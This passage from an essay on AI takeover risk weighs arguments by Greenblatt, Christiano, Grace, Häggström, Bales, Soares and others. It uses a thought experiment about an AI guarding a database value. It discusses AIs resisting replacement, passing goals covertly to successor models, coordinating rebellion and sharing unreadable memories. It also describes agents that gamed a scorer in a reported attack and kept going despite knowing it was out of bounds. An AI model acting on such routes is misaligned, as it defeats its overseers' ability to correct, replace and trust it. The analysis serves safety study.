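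Fanaticism would be a handicap in other ways. An AI that is secretly preparing a takeover has less time for the work its developers judge it by. And if the developers decide to replace it with a model that has different goals, an ordinary AI can accept that, but a fanatical one has to resist because it would lose everything it cares about.

A fanatical AI could still wait for better odds, but developers would probably replace it first, unless it could pass its goal on to its successor. As long as models are replaced quickly and people choose the goals of each new one, early detection seems to be a real safeguard. It becomes much weaker if AIs do most of the work of training the next generation.

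Patel used a similar idea to argue that smaller disasters would come first. If an AI killed a thousand people to increase a company's quarterly profits, he expected society to insist on solving the problem before going any further. Greenblatt thought people might well react without solving the problem. Companies might train away the particular behaviour that caused each disaster, making incidents rarer but more serious. The United States and China might both know that the underlying problem remained but carry on because each feared falling behind.

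The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack fits Greenblatt's picture better than Patel's. OpenAI deactivated the main model involved and released more capable ones within months. But nobody died in that attack, so it is weak evidence about how governments would respond to something much worse. Greenblatt also thought that ordinary measures, such as careful testing and enough openness for outsiders to check the results, might well work if companies accepted the cost and delay.

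### Agents that do not maximise

These calculations all assume that the AI compares its options consistently and always takes the best one. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questions whether AIs will behave like this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that no physical system can maximise perfectly, because the necessary calculations are far too large. Real systems only pursue their goals to some degree.

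An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature by very limited means. A more sophisticated one might also open and close the windows. At the far extreme, Grace imagines a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Very useful machines could fall between these extremes, following a huge number of rules for what to do in each situation. One of them might tidy a house every day without ever looking for a new way to do it, let alone one that involved taking over the world.

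A system of this kind might change a database entry from 0.71 to 1 whenever it came across such an entry, because similar edits had earned reward in training. It would have no plan for dealing with an engineer who changed it back. This would annoy the company but wouldn't endanger anyone else.

Some researchers expect AIs to become more consistent, because an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards and so has a reason to fix them. Grace replies that a confused agent may not know how. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences form a circle. The agent notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. The circle remains, because it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, and now values bananas, oranges and pears equally.

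Grace also expects buyers to be wary of AIs that pursue a goal by any means. Employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who tries to help the company in unexpected ways. If extreme maximisers tend to cause trouble, companies have a commercial reason to build milder AIs, although they may care less about trouble for other people.

In 2022, Grace guessed that AI systems were mostly like collections of reflexes. That no longer describes the best agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face invented many new ways to get past a scorer, but they sometimes had scruples or put the group ahead of their own scores, which a consistent score maximiser would not do. Current agents seem to be somewhere in the middle of Grace's range from reflexes to consistent maximisers, and nobody knows how far along it an AI has to be before a takeover becomes a serious possibility.

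An inconsistent agent could still cause a disaster by recklessly attempting a takeover that an agent that calculated better would have rejected. But Grace's argument weakens the inference from "a takeover would serve this AI's goal" to "this AI will attempt one". That inference matters more when the goal is as small as changing a database entry, because the benefit of a takeover may be slight.

### When every AI is waiting for the others

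Barnett's argument and the hope of early detection both depend partly on other AIs opposing one that misbehaves. Christiano worries that this protection could disappear all at once. While takeover is impossible, any AI that tries it will lose, so every AI behaves well, whatever it wants. If AIs later become able to take over by acting together, the same AIs might all find it worthwhile. People could infer little from their earlier good behaviour about what they would do next.

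Christiano compares a rebellion by AIs to a coup, which has two stable outcomes. If each AI expects the others to stay loyal, it stays loyal too, because they would crush it if it rebelled. But an AI has much less to fear from rebelling if it expects the others to rebel as well.

In the hundred-year example, a bargain makes each AI less willing to join a takeover. Suppose that the chance that a joint takeover succeeds equals the share of AIs that join it, that an AI that joins a failed attempt gets nothing, and that one that stays out keeps whatever it had. If each AI has only a quiet edit to fall back on, it should join once it expects more than about 20% of the others to do so. If each has a bargain it trusts, the threshold is about 82%. In both cases, everyone staying out is stable and so is everyone joining, but it takes a much bigger shock to move the AIs from staying out to joining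 when they already have most of what they want.

Christiano mentions war as one such shock, because it would make strange behaviour harder for people to notice and correct. A rebellion could also build gradually, with a few AIs acting first and others joining as they saw humans losing control. The AIs might tell one another when they thought it was time to act.

AIs with tiny goals would have little to fight over after a joint takeover. Carlsmith notes that AIs with different goals would have to share whatever they won, which makes a joint takeover less attractive to each of them. That is true of an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples, since both need steel. But a thousand AIs that each want a different database entry to read 1 can all get what they want. For the same reason, people could easily offer every one of them a deal.

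Patel accepted that companies may train thousands of agents to cooperate on a task, but he doubted that this would lead billions of AIs, including models from rival companies, to join an uprising. Greenblatt replied that AIs are more alike than they seem, because developers train each new model partly on data from earlier ones. Google DeepMind had found that some of its models kept producing despairing comments about their own failures. The trait came from data generated by earlier models, and it persisted even after the developers removed every example that looked like despair. Companies might also let their AIs share memories that people can't read, which would give the AIs common habits and a private way to communicate.

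These are reasons to expect similar behaviour within a family of models, and perhaps some similarity between families, but they fall well short of showing that billions of AIs would rebel together. Greenblatt put the chance of some kind of AI takeover by 2040 at around 35% or 40%, but that estimate covers every route, including ones he and Patel hadn't discussed. Patel ended the conversation more worried about destructive cheating but still not convinced that a takeover was very likely.

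Greenblatt also described a route that would need far fewer participants, because no AI would have to persuade billions of others to join it. The AIs that a company uses to train its next model could give that model their own goals, and that model could do the same for its successor. For a long time, people might see nothing that looked like a rebellion.

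## What indifference to human values means for people

Many people who hear the database story object that an AI clever enough to take over the world would realize that changing one number isn't worth the trouble. This implies that AIs would abandon such goals as they became more intelligent. If they wouldn't, people might one day live under an AI that understood them very well but didn't care what happened to them.

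### Whether the AI would drop its goal

Suppose an engineer asks the AI whether protecting rainforests would be a better goal than keeping a database entry at 1. Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that, while the AI is thinking this over, its only standard for comparing goals is its present goal. It would therefore ask which goal would keep the entry at 1 for longer, and guarding the entry would almost always win. On Hume's view, applied here to machines, reasoning can show the AI how to get what it wants, but the AI could reject that want only because of something else it wanted. Everitt and colleagues conclude that developers have to build good goals into an AI, because such goals will not emerge automatically as it gets smarter.

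The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see beyond its narrow outlook and recognise a worthier goal. Häggström answered that an AI that did this could never have had paperclips as its final goal, and must have wanted to make them only until it found something better. This is true by definition, but it leaves open whether anyone could build an AI with a goal that fixed. Häggström later conceded that his answer was somewhat circular for this reason.

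An AI can also know what people want without wanting it itself. A burglar may look for a widow's ring in her bedroom because he knows how much she treasures it. The database AI would have to understand that engineers value accurate records to predict that they would restore the 0.71. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung allows that a superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human and still have no motive to do what they recommend. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed this on a small scale when they recognised that the attack was out of bounds and carried on.

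People sometimes give up a goal after thinking about it, but they usually have many goals and can judge one by the others, as when someone leaves a well-paid job to see more of their children. The AI in the story has no other goal to judge its number by. Dung adds that people don't reason their way out of basic drives such as the need for food and air, and that an AI's final goal might be more like one of these drives.

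### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way the orthogonality thesis supports warnings about AI. They reconstruct the usual argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

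They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill in achieving whatever goal one is given. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Using the instrumental meaning throughout would repair the logic, but Müller and Cannon doubt that the first premise would then be true. A program that only plays Go has no information about the world beyond the board, so it can't threaten anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about that world and work out, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. They compare the Go-only program to a foot soldier who follows orders well but can't see, as a general can, that losing one battle might win the war. They ask why an AI that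 could widen its view this far wouldn't also consider whether winning at Go matters.

They illustrate the problem with a vastly improved Go program. Defenders of the risk argument expect the program to work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but don't seem to expect it to work out that some things are more important than winning.

Häggström replies that the program could consider both thoughts but needn't accept both. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Whether "killing everyone is bad" is true depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means that the program wins fewer games, the statement may be false. If "bad" means more suffering in the world, the program can agree with the statement and still have no reason to care.

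This reply seems right but incomplete. An AI that moves from thinking about one database to thinking about power stations and governments has greatly widened its view, but only of the means to its goal. Müller and Cannon do have a good case against the claim that such an AI couldn't reflect on the goal itself. But what it would do after reflecting depends on what else it cares about.

### If there are moral truths

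Häggström's reply is weaker if some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants. An intelligent AI might then discover that forging a record at humanity's expense is wrong, and stop. Häggström calls this a "tall order" because it needs three controversial claims to be true together:

- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism, as Häggström uses the term: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
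- Moral internalism: an agent that knows them will act on them.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold only a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or in which other motives can outweigh moral ones.

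Even the strong version may not help, because it affects how we should describe what a machine says but doesn't stop the machine from harming people. Strong internalists say that a professor who teaches ethics brilliantly but feels no inclination to behave well isn't making genuine moral judgements, only using the words. Dung points out that they would have to say the same of a machine that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

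*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a forum essay, is more hopeful. It puts the chance that moral realism is true at about 85%. It also gives even odds to the argument that we should act as if realism were true, because otherwise nothing matters and it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. That argument is about whether people should worry, not about what an AI would do. Many people who reject moral realism would also reject the premise that nothing matters without it. Häggström, for example, doubts that realism is true but still argues about ethics almost every day.

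A moral AI might not be good news for people either. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. An AI that acted on that morality might convert all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, he suggested leaving the Milky Way to us and using the other galaxies for pleasure. The AI in the database story would presumably give up trying to change its number if it became moral in this way, but people would still not be in charge.

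### Values learned from human writing

Today's models learn from what people write, which is another reason to doubt that an AI would be indifferent to people. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. If someone asks a model to design the most productive paperclip factory, it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because hardly anything in its training makes that a plausible next step.

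Heylighen also argues that no intelligent system could do without such values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. The real world offers far more possibilities, and people cope because their many values, from disgust at bitter food to concern for a friend, focus their attention on what is relevant. An agent that judged every step only by its effect on paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle, including rust, termites and nesting birds, and would never finish. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem.

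Chess is an awkward example for this argument because chess programs beat every human player without examining 10⁸⁸ games and with no goal except winning. They have good ways of estimating which moves are promising. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts usually work only for one kind of problem. But a language model has learned what is relevant to a huge range of problems, and it could use that knowledge for a purpose that most of the people whose writing it learned from would condemn. Crime novelists, for example, know what a poisoner would have to think about. A dangerous AI also doesn't need to remove every obstacle, since a takeover can be worthwhile to it even if the database entry remains in slight danger.

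The claim about human writing is stronger. A model that has learned from billions of documents by people who mostly disapprove of murder probably starts with some tendency to disapprove of it too. But developers then train it further, and the agents in the July attack were language models that later training had made extremely persistent. Dung thinks reinforcement learning gives some support to the orthogonality thesis, because it can train a system to maximise almost any reward, including a meaningless one. This assumes that the reward determines the goal, which Turner disputes. Dung also leaves open whether the same is true of the much wider abilities a superintelligence would need.

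Heylighen makes an exception for AIs that could copy themselves without people's help. If the best copiers became the most common, these AIs might evolve a drive to survive and start competing with people for electricity.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some writers of arguing that an intelligent AI could have bad goals, then reasoning as if they had shown that it probably would. This is a fair warning for anyone reasoning from the database story. Heylighen's argument gives a reason to think that training on human writing would rarely produce an AI indifferent to everything except a number, though it doesn't show that such an AI is impossible.

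### When an AI would change its own goal

Häggström describes one situation in which even a paperclip maximiser would give up its goal. A more powerful AI captures it, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The maximiser changes its goal because obeying leads to more paperclips.

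*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) identifies three conditions that usually have to hold for an AI to change its own goal. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how others will treat it, and those others must be able to see at least part of its goal. In the paper's fictional example, a paperclip maximiser needs its programmers to trust it, so it rewrites its goal to also count their wishes, and later the flourishing of humanity. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

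The AI in the database story might have a similar reason to change. In the hundred-year example, a bargain that people were sure to keep was worth 78.5 good years, against 18.9 for a quiet edit. If engineers would bargain only with an AI that hated breaking promises, the database AI would gain almost 60 good years by becoming that kind of AI. But the engineers would need to be able to check that it had really changed, which developers can't yet do reliably. The AI in the fictional example also checks whether it has really changed, by searching its own code for anything that might turn it back into a paperclip maximiser.

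This pressure to change disappears once an AI no longer depends on anyone. Miller and colleagues think that the orthogonality thesis applies in full to an AI that is by far the most powerful agent. If the database AI still has its original goal when it takes over, this pressure will not give it a reason to adopt a kinder one.

Miller and colleagues think that a wireheaded AI's goal was always a high number in its own record of progress, and that its developers were wrong about that goal. Doing its task had been the only way to get a high number, so wireheading might also look like a change of goal.

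### From AI power to human loss

If the AI takes over with its goal unchanged, people lose control of their future, but they don't necessarily lose everything else. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes two kinds of power. One is the power to do things, such as curing a disease, which one person can gain without anyone else losing it. The other is power over people, the ability to make them act as they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach can have power over a team without wronging the players, but illegitimate power over someone always takes something away from them. Instrumental convergence mainly predicts that AIs will seek the power to do things. An argument that people will lose out has to explain why this would lead to power over people, or why the AIs' activities would leave people worse off in some other way.

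Bales describes three forms of disempowerment. The table applies them to the database story and adds extinction, which Bales treats as a separate matter.

| What happens to people | What it means | Whether the database AI would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | The AI has illegitimate power over them | Almost certainly, over anyone who could change the entry |
| Disenfranchisement | They no longer influence how civilisation develops | Probably, because they might develop weapons or a rival AI |
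| Incapacitation | They can no longer build good lives for themselves | Only if guarding the entry uses what they need or restricts most of what they do |
| Extinction | They all die | Only as a side effect, or if the AI thinks the entry is safer without them |

An AI might want power over people because it needs their work or because they might interfere with it. Bales notes that these reasons give an AI a lasting motive to dominate people only if its abilities fall within a certain range. A weak AI can't dominate people, and an extremely capable one may not need their work or be threatened by them. The database AI might need people to run power stations at first. Later, its main reason to control them would be that they could build another AI as capable as itself.

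How much people lose also depends on how much the AI wants. Bales expects far worse results from goals that cover long periods and large scales than from modest ones, such as giving advice about a stock within the next minute. The database goal has features of both. It concerns only eight bytes, but the AI may want to control them forever, and it may care about tiny changes in the probability of success, which Bales also treats as the mark of a broad goal. If people could still destroy the database, the AI might treat them well to avoid provoking them, but they would also be the greatest remaining danger to the number.

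Bales finds the case for human disempowerment fairly strong if AIs are far more capable than people and pursue very broad goals without limit, but considers the arguments for expecting such AIs speculative. The database story shows how people could lose control to an AI that wished them no harm and needed almost nothing they owned. It doesn't show that such an AI is likely, because it assumes that the AI cares only about its number and can defeat everyone who objects.

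### Whether people would survive

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them all, for two reasons. First, people and other living things contain energy that the AI could use. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning the plants and animals in a square metre releases about ten times as much energy as sunlight brings to that area in a day. The AI could get far more energy from the Sun, but it could take both, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze. Second, people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever.

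The first reason applies much better to a paperclip maximiser than to the database AI, which would use extra energy only to protect its entry. The second applies to both. But one commenter on the post thought watching people would be easy, because even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what the person needs to stay alive.

How much the database AI would gain by killing everyone depends on how much risk people still pose to the entry and how long the AI cares about the entry. In the hundred-year example, the entry faces a 0.1% risk each year after a takeover. The table shows how much longer the AI could expect the entry to stay at 1 by removing people's share of that risk.

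| Share of the danger that comes from people | Gain if the AI cares about a century | Gain if it cares about all future years |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.4 years | 1,000 years |
| A tenth | 6 months | 111 years |
| A millionth | 2.5 minutes | 9 hours |

An attempt to kill everyone might also fail, which would give the survivors a strong reason to destroy the database. If failure meant losing the entry for good, a 2.5% chance of it would cancel the 2.4 years gained in the first row by an AI that guards its number for a century. For an AI that cared about all future years equally, it would take about a 50% chance of failure to cancel the gain of 1,000 years. The second AI is therefore much more dangerous to people, even though both guard the same number. If people are almost harmless, as in the last row, a two-in-a-million chance of failure is enough to make sparing them the better choice for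 either AI.

People could also die without the AI trying to kill them. If it kept building defences, the waste heat and pollution could make the Earth uninhabitable, and an indifferent AI would do nothing to prevent this unless it still needed people. An AI that was satisfied with modest defences might change the climate very little.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Christiano replied to Soares that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. His main reason was that a powerful AI would have to give up very little to spare people. He guessed that killing everyone would give the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. He also thought a fairly advanced AI civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources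 to keep the chance of serious trouble from people well below one in a billion.

Sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that a very weak preference could decide whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they doubt exist. Christiano saw many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it, and knew of no convincing account of AI psychology that ruled them out. But a weak preference could also lead an AI to harm people, if it slightly disliked them or wanted to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre.

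Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but doubted that this would save us. People who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that animals no longer suffered, and an AI slightly fond of people might likewise replace us with something it liked better, which Soares counted as killing us. In the database story, such an AI might prefer a version of humanity that was happy and had no interest in computers.

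Another commenter suggested that AIs trained on human culture might respect the boundaries of other beings without being fond of them. Such AIs wouldn't create people if none existed, but they would avoid trampling on existing people. This seems a more promising kind of slight concern, because it would rule out replacing people with something better.

Soares and Christiano disagree partly about which question to answer. Soares wanted to explain why an AI with no concern for people would kill them, and repeatedly said that whether real AIs would have some concern was a separate matter. Christiano thought that was the main question. The AI in the database story has no concern for people by assumption, so Soares's argument is the relevant one for it, although the argument about resources is much weaker in this case. Real models are unlikely to be so single-minded. Even in the July attack, a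 few agents refused to take part or objected to deceiving someone, which suggests that weak scruples can survive in a model that is mostly pursuing a score. But the attack went ahead anyway, so such scruples may have little effect.

Slight concern for people would also protect them less during a struggle than after one. Christiano thought people were most likely to die because AIs were fighting one another, when a few days' delay could make one side lose the war. A weak AI might kill many people during a takeover because it had no safer way to stop them from resisting. In both cases, the AI would have to give up much more than a trillionth of what it wanted to spare people.

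One commenter gave a 50% chance that a takeover by AIs with the wrong goals would kill more than 99% of people, and a one-in-three chance that it would kill everyone. The commenter later lowered the first figure to about 20%, but still gave a 40% chance that more than half of humanity would die. These are rough guesses about AIs in general, not about one whose goal is to change a number in a database. Christiano said he would be about equally concerned whether the chance of billions of deaths was 10%, 50% or 90%, because all three were unacceptable and he also cared about what kind of civilisation people could build if they survived.
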